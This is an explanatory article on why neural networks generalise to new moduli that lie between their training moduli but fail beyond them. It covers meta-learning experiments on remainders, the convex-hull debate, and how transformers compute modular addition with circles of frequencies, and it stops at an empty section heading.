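# Interpolation and extrapolation in neural networks: why models handle new moduli between those they trained on but fail far outside them

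## What do interpolation and extrapolation mean, and why test them with remainders?

Interpolation is generalisation to cases that lie between those a learner has already met, and extrapolation is generalisation to cases beyond them. Someone who knows the temperature at noon and at two o'clock can interpolate to estimate it at one o'clock, but has to extrapolate to estimate it at midnight. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, point to early technical uses of the terms in the 1940s by Kolmogorov and Wiener, who both studied random processes over time. They used "extrapolation" for predicting the future of a process and "interpolation" for estimating its value between two observations. Machine learning researchers have since adopted both terms, and many think that artificial neural networks interpolate well and extrapolate badly.

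That view is hard to test on photographs or prose, where nobody can say exactly what lies between two examples. It is easier to test on arithmetic. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained networks to compute remainders for some divisors and tested them on others. The networks did far better on new divisors that lay between the training ones than on new divisors larger than all of them.

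The expression x mod m means the remainder after dividing x by m, the modulus. So 17 mod 5 is 2, because 17 is three fives plus 2. 20 mod 5 is 0, and 3 mod 5 is 3, because 3 is smaller than 5. On a graph, as x increases, the remainder climbs one step at a time from 0 to m − 1, then drops back to 0 and starts again, so the line looks like a saw blade. A larger modulus makes the teeth wider and taller. On the whole numbers from 0 to 99, the range that Bencomo and colleagues use, modulus 5 produces twenty small teeth and modulus 40 produces two and a half large ones.

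### How a network comes to compute a remainder

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input (here a number, given as a string of eight bits or as a small image), passes it through several layers of multiplication and addition, and outputs a prediction. A loss function measures the gap between predictions and true values as a single number. For remainders, Bencomo and colleagues use the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences. If a network outputs 4 for 17 mod 5, where the answer is 2, its squared error on that example is 4. Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Each training step moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

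The training examples alone do not determine what the network does on other inputs. A learner given the pairs 1→1, 2→2 and 3→3 could conclude that the rule is x mod 5, x mod 50, or simply x. Its choice depends on its inductive bias, which Tom Mitchell defined in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from agreement with the training examples (quoted in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics*, 2025). The architecture, input encoding, training algorithm and initial weights all contribute to this bias. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues for "soft" biases, where the model can represent almost any function but favours the simpler ones that fit the examples. Fujisawa and Kanai (2022), in *Logical Tasks for Measuring Extrapolation and Rule Comprehension*, warn that building in a strong bias designed for one task amounts to the developer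 solving part of that task by hand.

Meta-learning puts the bias into the initial weights. It trains on many tasks so that a new one needs only a few examples, and here a task is the remainder function for one modulus. The method in the remainder experiments, Meta-SGD, looks for starting weights θ and step sizes α such that one step of gradient descent gives good weights for whichever task comes up:

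θ′ = θ − α ⊙ ∇L(θ)

L is the loss on the adaptation examples, which are a handful of pairs (x, x mod m) from the current task. ∇L is the gradient of L, and ⊙ is elementwise multiplication, so each weight has its own step size. An outer loop measures the loss of θ′ on further pairs from the same task, averages it over tasks from the training task distribution, and adjusts θ and α to reduce that average. The network never receives m as an input, so it can learn about a new modulus only from the adaptation examples.

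In-context learning also infers a task from examples, but the examples go into the input and the weights stay unchanged, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains for prompts to language models. The two are less distinct than they seem. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) treats in-context learning as a product of meta-training, and cites as a precursor a 2001 network that learned regression problems with its weights fixed. *Learning without training* (2025) shows that adding context to the input has the same effect on the output as a particular change to one layer's weights. The difference still matters when comparing experiments. Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) use in-context learning in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*. They give a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, a sequence in which each number x is followed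 by (ax + c) mod m. The model must infer a, c and m from the sequence.

### A new pair, a larger input, a new modulus

Papers on modular arithmetic use the word "generalisation" for quite different tests. Most keep one modulus throughout and withhold pairs of numbers. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) popularised the use of such small algorithmic datasets to study generalisation, and gave the name "grokking" to the sudden rise in test accuracy that can come long after a network has fitted its training examples. A common version uses (x + y) mod 97. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) follows the original in training on a random half of the pairs. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trains on only 1,882 of the 97² = 9,409 possible pairs and tests on the other 7,527, but each number from 0 to 96 still appears in training about 39 times on average.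 The network is therefore tested on new pairs of numbers it has already seen, with the same modulus, and a perfect score doesn't show what it would do with modulus 98.

Other experiments keep the modulus, and therefore the function, the same but make the input larger. *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains an odd result: transformers that learn addition modulo 100 on short numbers can also do it on longer ones, but transformers that learn addition modulo 101 cannot. In decimal notation, only the last two digits affect the remainder modulo 100. For example, 11,234 + 15,678 has the same remainder as 34 + 78, so a model can ignore the higher digits that were absent in training. Modulo 101, those digits also affect the remainder.

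A new modulus defines a new function, and so a new task. Ousherovitch and Wang (2026) study the general case in *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks*. They train on functions from a family indexed by a parameter, then try to infer the function at a parameter value outside those used in training. In their example, the training data covers cannon shots at launch speeds from 30 to 60, and the target speed is 65. They distinguish this "task extrapolation" from success on longer inputs, and they concede that it is ill-posed unless the tasks share some structure, since infinitely many rules fit the training tasks but give different results beyond them.

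One test can be interpolation in one respect and extrapolation in another. In the 20-20 test, Bencomo and colleagues train on moduli 1 to 20 and test on moduli 21 to 40, with inputs from 0 to 99 in both phases. In the largest setting, the adaptation examples include all hundred inputs, so no input is new, but the modulus is outside the training range. Some outputs are too, because moduli up to 20 leave remainders no higher than 19, while modulus 40 leaves remainders up to 39.

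The encoding of a number can have the same effect. Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, describes a simple network trained only on even binary numbers to copy its input. Given 0011, which is 3, it typically answers 0010, which is 2. Although 3 lies between 2 and 4, its binary form ends in 1, and every training example ended in 0.

### What counts as inside

By the simplest definition, a case is inside the training range if it falls between the smallest and largest training values. For inputs with several coordinates, *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences* (2019) applies this rule to each coordinate separately, so the region inside is a box.

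A tighter definition uses the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. In a plane, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. If the training points are (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), the hull is a triangle. The point (4, 4) lies in both the box and the hull, while (9, 9) lies only in the box. When the training points all lie on a line or a flat slice of a larger space, Ord's *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) keeps "extrapolation" for points further along that slice and uses "hyperpolation" for points off it. Marcus's odd numbers are a case of hyperpolation, because the even numbers used in training all have 0 as their last bit and no weighted sum of zeros makes a 1.

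Under the strictest of the usual definitions, a model interpolates when a case lies within the support of the training distribution, roughly the set of cases that training could have drawn, and extrapolates when the case lies outside it. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) uses this definition to measure extrapolation by how far models that agree everywhere on the support can disagree at a given distance from it. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) similarly describes interpolation as prediction where the training data are dense enough.

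A few authors instead define interpolation by how accurately the model predicts. *Can machines learn density functionals?* (2025), a review of machine learning in quantum chemistry, places a system in the domain of interpolation if the model predicts it accurately. This may suit a chemist who wants to know where to trust a model, but it can't help test whether networks interpolate better than they extrapolate, because it makes the answer yes by definition.

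How to classify the other remainder experiment, the Odd-Even test, depends on the definition used. Bencomo and colleagues train on odd moduli and test on even ones up to 40. Modulus 20, for example, lies within the range of the odd moduli, 1 to 39, and within their convex hull, which for single numbers is the same interval. But it lies outside the support, because training uses only odd moduli. Bencomo and colleagues call the test interpolation and its tasks out-of-distribution, and both descriptions are correct, except that modulus 40 is strictly just outside the range. Ousherovitch and Wang use "outside the support" and "outside the convex hull" almost interchangeably, which works for their cannon tasks but would not work here.

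### The dispute over the convex hull

Balestriero and colleagues argue that the hull is a nearly useless guide to where networks succeed on the data they usually handle. They start from a theorem about points scattered evenly in a ball of d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of N earlier ones unless N exceeds about 2^(d/2)/d. For d = 100, that is about 11 trillion points. The figure is only a rough guide because the theorem concerns the limit of large d, but no image collection is anywhere near that size, and images have far more than 100 pixels. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already given the intuition that in high dimensions nearly all of an object's volume lies close to its boundary, so most new points fall outside the hull in some direction.

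Balestriero and colleagues found that this problem remains even when data vary in only a few ways. They tested points on a one-dimensional curve that bends through many dimensions, and the number of points needed for new ones to fall inside the hull still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the curve. They also tested the internal features of ResNet-18, a standard image network that describes each image with 512 numbers. With ten of those numbers, picked at random, 90% of ImageNet test photographs fell inside the hull of the training photographs. With twenty it was 26%, and with thirty 1%. Networks of this kind still classify new images well. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the networks succeed while extrapolating, and that the field needs a better geometric definition of interpolation and extrapolation.

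Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the use of the hull but disputes the coordinates in which it is drawn. His simplest example has two neurons, each of which responds most strongly to its own preferred position along a line. If two positions on the line are the training points, the hull is the segment that joins them, and every position between them is inside it. When the same positions are plotted by the activity of the two neurons, they trace a curve. The hull is then the straight chord between the ends of the curve, and every intermediate position is outside it.

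He then looked for such hidden coordinates in networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. To compress the 128 activities of the last hidden layer, he used an autoencoder, a network that passes its input through a narrow layer and then rebuilds it. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy. In those coordinates, nearly all the test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

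Compression can also make extrapolation look like interpolation, as Balestriero and colleagues showed. Each corner of a high-dimensional cube lies outside the hull of the others, but they found that popular methods for plotting such data in two dimensions make the corners look as if they don't. Bonnasse-Gahot partly addresses this problem. He fed the activities rebuilt from his few coordinates back into the classifier and checked that it still worked, so those coordinates keep what the network uses. Other coordinates would too, however, and a different curved map could move the edge of the hull.

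His other finding, which matters more in practice, is that distance to the nearest training example predicted correct classification much better than hull membership did. With sixteen coordinates, only about half of the test images fell inside the hull, so he could compare them with those outside. Images inside the hull but far from any training example were at risk of being misclassified, while images just outside it were mostly classified correctly. A few combinations of network and distance measure were exceptions, including one with a weak classifier of photographs.

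In a larger test of the same idea, *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024), Li, Rubungo and colleagues ran more than 700 tests that looked like extrapolation, for instance by removing every compound of one chemical element from the training data. Their best network still scored an R² above 0.95, where 1 is perfect, on 85% of the single-element tests in one large database. The models describe an element by properties such as its electronegativity and its place in the periodic table, and a missing element's properties usually lie among those of its neighbours. In the successful tests, most materials lay in regions that the training data covered well, while the failures came mainly from materials outside those regions. Conversely, an input between two training inputs can count as extrapolation. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks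 with Bayesian last layer* (2023) judges hull membership by a network's learned features, which can vary arbitrarily between the two inputs.

As a number, the modulus m = 20 lies halfway between 19 and 21. But if each remainder function is described by its hundred values on the inputs 0 to 99, x mod 20 is not a weighted average of the functions for odd moduli. The average of x mod 19 and x mod 21 is 10.5 at x = 20, where the right answer is 0, and its mean squared error over all hundred inputs is about 25. No other weighted average works either. Remainders are never negative, so the average can be 0 at x = 20 only if every modulus in it divides 20. The only odd moduli that do are 1 and 5, which never give a remainder above 4, whereas 19 mod 20 is 19. The same argument rules out every even modulus up to 40. A network that does well on the Odd-Even test therefore can't be averaging the functions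 it was trained on, and must be interpolating in m or in some internal quantity that varies with m.

### Why remainders suit the question

Remainders follow an exact rule. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (2025) contrasts ordinary data, drawn from an unknown distribution, with datasets of this kind, where a fixed operation determines every answer and all the input-output pairs can be listed. So when a network gets a remainder badly wrong, the label is not at fault. Bencomo and colleagues add random noise to their examples, but its standard deviation is 0.1, a tenth of the gap between consecutive remainders.

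A single number, the modulus m, also identifies each task. With one coordinate, the hull is an interval, so the problem with high dimensions doesn't arise as long as we measure tasks by m. Experimenters can then say how far outside the training range a test lies, which is hard to do for a new style of photograph.

Remainders also let researchers withhold tasks cleanly. Tao and colleagues exclude every test modulus from the training data and draw the training moduli from a range that extends 20% past the largest test modulus, so the test moduli are new but still within the training range. This is much harder with crystals. Li and colleagues note that removing all cubic crystals from a database leaves slightly distorted versions of the same structures. Some overlap remains even with remainders, since x mod 20 and x mod 30 are equal for 40 of the 100 inputs from 0 to 99, and a network that treated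 modulus 30 as modulus 20 would still get those 40 right.

Finally, there is no largest modulus, so a test can go as far beyond the training range as the experimenter likes and still have definite right answers. The inputs must grow too. For inputs x from 0 to 99, the remainder is x itself for every modulus of 100 or more, so there is no sawtooth pattern left to predict.

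## What happens when a network trained on some moduli is tested on others?

In the experiment by Bencomo and colleagues, a network trained on odd moduli typically missed the remainders for even moduli by about 1. The same kind of network, trained on moduli 1 to 20, missed the remainders for moduli 21 to 40 by about 10, a larger error than it would have made by giving one well-chosen answer to every question.

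Bencomo and colleagues were mainly interested in how much of a network's inductive bias comes from its architecture and how much from its initial weights, rather than in modular arithmetic. To find out, they meta-trained 430 models on three kinds of task. They presented the work at the Cognitive Science Society's annual meeting in San Francisco in the summer of 2025. The proceedings version cites a table of the 20-20 results but lacks the appendix that contains it, so those numbers appear only in the February 2025 preprint.

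### One step from learned starting weights

Meta-SGD, the method used in the experiment, extends an earlier method called MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning). In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) proposed choosing a network's initial weights, θ, so that one or a few steps of gradient descent on a new task would give good results. The network needn't do well on any task before those steps. MAML learns only θ. Its step size, α, is a single number, usually fixed in advance. The adapted weights, θ′, are computed from θ with a gradient step, so the outer loop that adjusts θ has to take the gradient of an expression that already contains a gradient.

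Li, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-SGD*, replaced the single step size with one per weight, which the outer loop also learns. Some weights can move a lot and others hardly at all, so the step need not follow the steepest way down. They compared Meta-SGD with MAML on sine curves of varying height, frequency and phase, allowing each method one step. With five examples per curve, the mean squared error was 0.90 for Meta-SGD and 1.13 for MAML. With twenty, the errors were 0.31 and 0.48.

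When the loss is the mean squared error, the Meta-SGD step has a simple form. Suppose a task supplies K adaptation examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), and f(x) is the network's output before adaptation. Then

θ′ = θ + (2/K) α ⊙ Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) ∇f(xᵢ)

For a given set of inputs, only the remainders yᵢ on the right-hand side depend on the modulus, so a new modulus can affect the weights only through a weighted sum of its remainders. But because the output is not linear in the weights, the adapted network can still produce curves that are not averages of the training curves.

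In principle, one gradient step can be enough. *Meta-Learning and Universality* (2017) proves that a sufficiently deep network with suitable starting weights can, after a single step, approximate any continuous function of the adaptation examples and a new input, provided the function doesn't depend on the order of the examples. The proof covers the mean squared error. So a large enough network could have starting weights from which one step gives the right remainders for moduli 21 to 40. The 20-20 test checks whether training on moduli 1 to 20 finds such weights.

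### The networks and their examples

Bencomo and colleagues used four common architectures. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. A convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters across an image. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps a running memory. A transformer compares all the elements of a sequence with one another. The CNNs received only images of the numbers. The other three architectures received either images or eight-bit strings, for seven combinations of architecture and input.

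The researchers tried sixteen sizes of each architecture, all of them small. The MLPs had two to eight layers of 8 to 64 units, and the LSTMs and transformers had one to four layers. After 10,000 rounds of meta-training, they kept the size that did best on unseen tasks from the training distribution and trained it until it stopped improving. They repeated this procedure with ten random seeds. Performance on moduli outside the training set was not used to select the networks.

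At test time, each network received 20, 40 or 100 adaptation examples from one modulus and took one Meta-SGD step. The sets of 20 and 40 used a random sample of the numbers from 0 to 99 as inputs, and the set of 100 used all of them. For comparison, the researchers also tested the networks on the training moduli, with fresh noise.

Twenty examples are nearly always enough to identify the modulus, at least for a learner that knows the outputs are remainders. Two moduli m < n give the same remainder only when x is a common multiple of both plus some number smaller than m. Among moduli up to 40, 20 and 40 agree most often, giving the same remainder on 60 of the hundred inputs. The chance that twenty random inputs all come from those 60 is about 0.6²⁰, or 4 in 100,000. When two remainders differ, they differ by at least 1, which is ten times the standard deviation of the noise. A lack of information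 about the modulus therefore can't explain large errors.

### Results of the two tests

The table gives mean squared errors. The first three columns of numbers are for meta-trained networks after one step. The last is for networks with the same architectures that started from random weights and took ten steps of AdamW, a form of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes.

| Test | Network and input | Training moduli, 20 examples | New moduli, 20 examples | New moduli, 100 examples | Random start: new moduli, 100 examples |
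|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-Even | MLP, image | 0.310 | 0.978 | 0.984 | 24.8 |
| Odd-Even | CNN, image | 0.441 | 1.205 | 0.966 | 26.6 |
| Odd-Even | LSTM, image | 0.123 | 0.873 | 1.300 | 10.0 |
| Odd-Even | Transformer, image | 0.884 | 2.476 | 1.414 | 8.8 |
| Odd-Even | MLP, bits | 0.404 | 1.021 | 1.050 | 25.4 |
| Odd-Even | LSTM, bits | 0.066 | 0.997 | 2.057 | 4.7 |
| Odd-Even | Transformer, bits | 1.218 | 2.095 | 1.566 | 9.7 |
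| 20-20 | LSTM, bits | 0.027 | 99.4 | 112.8 | 21.8 |

In the Odd-Even test, every combination did worse on the new moduli than on the old ones, but the errors on the new moduli stayed between about 0.9 and 2.5. For the bitstring LSTM with 20 examples, the error rose from 0.066 to 0.997, a factor of 15. In the 20-20 test, it rose from 0.027 to 99.4, a factor of almost 3,700. Bencomo and colleagues report a "catastrophic" drop in performance in that test for all the architectures.

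The LSTMs were the most accurate on the training moduli, but this advantage didn't carry over reliably to new ones. With all hundred examples, the bitstring LSTM had the lowest error of the seven combinations on odd moduli (0.045) and the highest on even ones. The extra examples made it worse on even moduli, where its error with 40 examples was 0.813.

That is odd, because with all hundred examples there is nothing left to infer. A lookup table that stored the examples would have an error of at most about 0.02, half from noise in the stored values and half from noise in the test values. The LSTM's errors of 2.057 in Odd-Even and 112.8 in 20-20 mean that it failed to fit answers it had just received. One gradient step from shared starting weights can store only some sets of answers accurately, and meta-training determines which.

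### What an error of 1 or 100 means

A mean squared error has no obvious scale, so it helps to compare it with some simple strategies. The simplest is to find the average remainder for a modulus and give that answer to every input. For modulus 5, the remainders are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, their average is 2, and the squared errors are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, which average 2. In general, the cost is

(m² − 1)/12

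The formula gives an average of about 48 over the even moduli from 2 to 40 and about 80 over moduli 21 to 40. It assumes complete cycles of remainders, but with inputs from 0 to 99 the last cycle is often incomplete, so the exact averages are about 47 and 78.

Another strategy is to copy the curve of a neighbouring training modulus. This works surprisingly badly. If a network answers modulus 20 with the curve for modulus 21, it is right for inputs 0 to 19. At 20 it answers 20 when the right answer is 0, and from 21 to 39 it is too low by 1. With each new tooth the two curves drift further apart, and more inputs fall in the gap between the two drops:

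| Inputs | Errors in the gap between the drops | Errors elsewhere | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | none | none | 0 |
| 20–39 | one of 20 | nineteen of 1 | 419 |
| 40–59 | two of 19 | eighteen of 2 | 794 |
| 60–79 | three of 18 | seventeen of 3 | 1,125 |
| 80–99 | four of 17 | sixteen of 4 | 1,412 |

If a network uses the remainders for modulus 21 as its answers for modulus 20, its mean squared error over the inputs 0 to 99 is 37.5. Using the remainders for modulus 19 instead gives an error of about 45. Even for modulus 10, where the remainders are smaller, using those for modulus 11 gives an error of about 20.

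The average error in the Odd-Even test, near 1, is far below all of these. It is about 98% lower than the error from the best constant guess, so the networks must be producing something close to the right sawtooth for moduli they weren't trained on.

The networks may still get many individual answers wrong. For modulus 20, a mean squared error of 1 over a hundred predictions could mean that every prediction is off by 1 and still wrong after rounding, or that 99 are perfect and one is off by 10. The second case could occur at x = 20, where the correct answer drops from 19 to 0 and a network that smooths the drop might answer 10. Bencomo and colleagues report squared errors, not the share of exact answers, so their results fit either case. Averaging over moduli hides more detail because large moduli can contribute much more to the total. A constant guess has a mean squared error of 0.25 for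 modulus 2 and 129 for modulus 40.

The 20-20 errors of 99.4 and 112.8 are above the 78 that a constant guess would give, so the network's predictions must vary in the wrong places. In the preprint's appendix, Bencomo and colleagues remark that the adapted LSTM's curves resemble those of training moduli, which suggests how this happens. If a network used the curve for modulus 20 for every modulus from 21 to 40, its error would be 37.5 for modulus 21, 120 for modulus 30 and 160 for modulus 40, with an average of about 126 over all twenty moduli. The LSTM's actual errors lie between 78 and 126, as one would expect from a network that roughly draws a sawtooth of the wrong width.

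Another possible cause is the size of the answers. Moduli up to 20 never leave a remainder above 19, so the networks may never have learned to output larger numbers. That can account for only a small part of the error. A network that computed every remainder correctly but answered 19 whenever the truth was higher would have an error of 57 for modulus 40, 12 for modulus 30 and 0.04 for modulus 21, with an average of about 18.5 over moduli 21 to 40. Most of the LSTM's error must come from getting the pattern wrong. New inputs can't be the cause, since every number from 0 to 99 was available in training.

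### Random weights did better

In Odd-Even, the meta-trained networks beat the random-start baselines in every combination, usually by a wide margin, but in 20-20 the ranking reversed. With a hundred examples, the bitstring LSTM that started from random weights had an error of 21.8, about a fifth of the meta-trained network's. Starting weights that had been excellent for moduli 1 to 20 were apparently worse than random ones for moduli 21 to 40. Bencomo and colleagues suggest that meta-learning may be a "blind" optimisation process that distils only structure present in the training tasks.

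The comparison is uneven, though, because the random networks took ten steps and the meta-trained ones took one. Bencomo and colleagues don't report what happens when the meta-trained networks take more steps, but there is some reason to expect an improvement. In *Meta-Learning and Universality*, MAML networks trained with five inner steps kept improving when they took more at test time, especially on sine curves from outside the training distribution. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, such a network could take a hundred steps without losing test accuracy. Meta-SGD might behave differently, since it tunes its step sizes for a single step and isn't trained to improve with a second.

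The baseline numbers are also puzzling. A network with small random weights gives outputs near 0, and always answering 0 would give an average error of about 165 over the even moduli. AdamW with the stated learning rate of 0.001 changes each weight by roughly 0.001 per step, so one step should hardly reduce that error. Yet the reported errors on even moduli after one step from random weights run from 10 to 42, all lower than the error of the best constant guess. Perhaps the baselines received more training than the description implies. This discrepancy makes the claim that random weights beat meta-trained ones less secure than the finding that the meta-trained ones failed, which needs only a calculated baseline.

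### Between the training moduli, or only near them?

The two tests differ in whether the new moduli lie inside the training range and in how close they are to the nearest training modulus. Every even modulus is 1 away from an odd one, while moduli 21 to 40 are 1 to 20 away from the nearest training modulus, with an average of 10.5. The networks might do well on Odd-Even because the test moduli lie between training moduli, or just because they are close to them. For image classifiers, Bonnasse-Gahot found that distance from the training examples mattered more than whether an image fell inside their convex hull.

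A third test could distinguish between the two explanations. For example, a network could be trained on moduli 1 to 10 and 31 to 40, then tested on moduli 11 to 30, which lie inside the range but up to ten away from any training modulus. The 20-20 results average the errors over all twenty moduli. Reporting the error for each modulus from 21 up would also help, because it would show whether performance collapses at the edge of the range or declines gradually.

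The Odd-Even test includes modulus 40, one above the largest training modulus. The bitstring LSTM's average error with 20 examples is 0.997, so if the test uses all twenty even moduli equally often, its error on modulus 40 is at most about 20. Guessing a constant for modulus 40 would give an error of 129, and copying the curve for modulus 39 would give 45. So one step outside the range, the network was still tracking the new modulus to some extent. This favours distance as the explanation, or at least counts against a sudden collapse at the edge, but it's a single modulus and the bound depends on equal sampling.

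Each test also had only twenty training moduli, and one of these, modulus 1, always leaves a remainder of 0. A network could fit so few tasks without finding anything they have in common. The largest networks had only eight layers, with hidden layers mostly a few dozen units wide, so we can't tell from this experiment whether much larger ones would fail in the same way.

### Other tasks and later experiments

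The study's other two kinds of task showed the same pattern. In concept learning, the networks saw some of sixteen objects with four two-valued features, such as colour and shape, and had to infer a logical rule that picks out certain objects. The test rules came from the same distribution as the training rules. With five examples, all seven combinations reached between 82% and 86% accuracy, while randomly initialised networks reached 64% to 73% after 200 steps. On Omniglot, a network had to tell twenty characters apart after five examples of each. Transformers reached 90% when trained on all thirty training alphabets, but 55% when trained only on the twelve ancient ones. CNNs fell only from 95% to 90%. The number of alphabets doesn't explain the drop, because training on five European alphabets was almost as good as training on all thirty. Bencomo and colleagues attribute the CNNs' stability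 to their built-in bias towards spatial patterns.

*Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (Tenenbaum and McCoy, 2026) examines what one-step adaptation does to a network's weights. Tenenbaum and McCoy used MAML to meta-train LSTMs and transformers on families of simple sequences. In one family, each task was to alternate two numbers, such as 5 42 5 42. They took a transformer's adapted weights for the pair (1, 5), added those for (2, 6) and subtracted those for (2, 5). The resulting transformer produced the sequences for (1, 6), although it had never adapted to that task. Across a hundred such sums, the outputs matched the intended sequences perfectly, scoring 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell to about 0 when they mixed weights from networks with different meta-learned starting points.

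So meta-training can arrange the adapted weights to mirror how the tasks vary, and similar directions for the modulus could help to explain the Odd-Even result. Tenenbaum and McCoy did not test remainders directly, but the tasks in one of their families differ in whether a number repeats an odd or even number of times, which is a remainder modulo 2. The transformers' sums of weights were least successful on this family, scoring 0.79 even under the most favourable description of the tasks. All the sums recombined values from within the training families, so they don't show whether the directions continue beyond the training range.

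Meta-trained networks sometimes fail even on values missing from inside the training range. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) reports tests of a network that learns rules from examples by a different form of meta-learning. One group of rules required repeating an input a set number of times. The network was trained on rules of lengths 2 to 8 and failed on any length outside that range, even for simple copying. When the researchers left only length 4 out of that range in training, the network could not reliably apply rules of length 4 either.

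## How can a network handle an unseen modulus within its training range?

A network that gets even moduli roughly right after training only on odd ones must contain something that varies with the modulus, but error scores can't show what it is. Researchers have learned more from two related tasks: addition modulo a single number, where they have worked out the whole procedure from the weights, and predicting sequences whose modulus changes from one sequence to the next. The procedure for one modulus doesn't transfer to another, so a network that handles many moduli must also infer which one applies.

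### Adding on a circle

A clock face adds modulo 12. Five hours after nine o'clock it is two o'clock, because the hour hand passes twelve and starts again. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that a small transformer trained to add modulo 113 uses much the same method. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. Its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed generalization known as grokking.

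The first layer of a transformer turns each number into a list of values, its embedding. In this network, the embedding of a number a consisted mainly of the sines and cosines of the angles 2πka/113, for a few whole numbers k, called frequencies. The cosine and sine of an angle are the coordinates of a point on a circle, so the network placed every number on several circles, one for each frequency. Consecutive numbers were 1/113 of a turn apart at frequency 1 and 14/113 of a turn apart at frequency 14.

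The middle layers then add the angles of the two inputs. With w standing for 2πk/113, they use two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The last layer gives each possible answer c a score, which is roughly a weighted sum over the frequencies of

cos(w(a + b − c))

If c is the right remainder, a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns at every frequency. Every cosine then reaches its maximum of 1, and all other answers score lower.

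The same method works for 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the right answer is 2. At frequency 1, each step is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 sits at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7 degrees. Their sum is 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. The scores, with equal weights, are:

| Possible answer | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 2 | Total |
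|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Frequency 1 alone picks the right answer, but the wrong answers 1 and 3 score fairly close to it. The second frequency widens the gap. Additional frequencies matter more with modulus 113, because at frequency 1 an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, numbers that differ by 8 are next to each other on the circle, since eight steps of 14/113 come to 112/113 of a turn. At frequency 35, the same numbers are almost opposite each other. A wrong answer that scores well on one circle therefore tends to score badly on another.

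To test whether the network depends on these circles, Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies from its output. Removing any one of the five made the loss much worse, while removing everything else improved it by 70%, so the other components were slightly harmful leftovers. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports a similar pattern in two-layer networks, where each neuron's frequencies fade during training until only one is left.

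### Rough remainders

Some networks combine the circles by adding the two angles (the "clock" method), while others average the two points (the "pizza" method). McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both are versions of one procedure, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. They tested this on multilayer perceptrons and transformers with one to four layers, for prime and composite moduli.

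The Chinese remainder theorem applies to moduli that split into factors with no common divisor greater than 1. Because 91 is 7 × 13, the remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13 together determine the remainder modulo 91, so one hard problem can be split into two easier ones. For example, if a number leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, its remainder modulo 91 is 10.

A neuron with a single frequency can do one of the easier parts of the task. With modulus 66 and frequency 11, the neuron's wave repeats 11 times over 66 numbers, or once every six, so its value depends only on the remainder modulo 6. With modulus 67, the wave repeats every 6.09 numbers. The numbers 0, 6, 12 and 18 no longer fall at exactly the same point in the wave, but they are close enough that the neuron responds to them similarly. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. A single group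 leaves many possible answers, but when several groups from different frequencies are combined, only the right answer clearly belongs to all of them.

A network needs only a few frequencies to do this. McCracken and colleagues prove that, if the frequencies are random, the number that is enough for the right answer to clearly outscore the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, four frequencies give at least a 50% chance that, for modulus 113, the right answer's score of 4 exceeds every other score by more than 0.4. Doubling the modulus raises the number given by the formula by less than one. The simplest networks, with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, learn every available frequency anyway.

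### A circle that closes at 113

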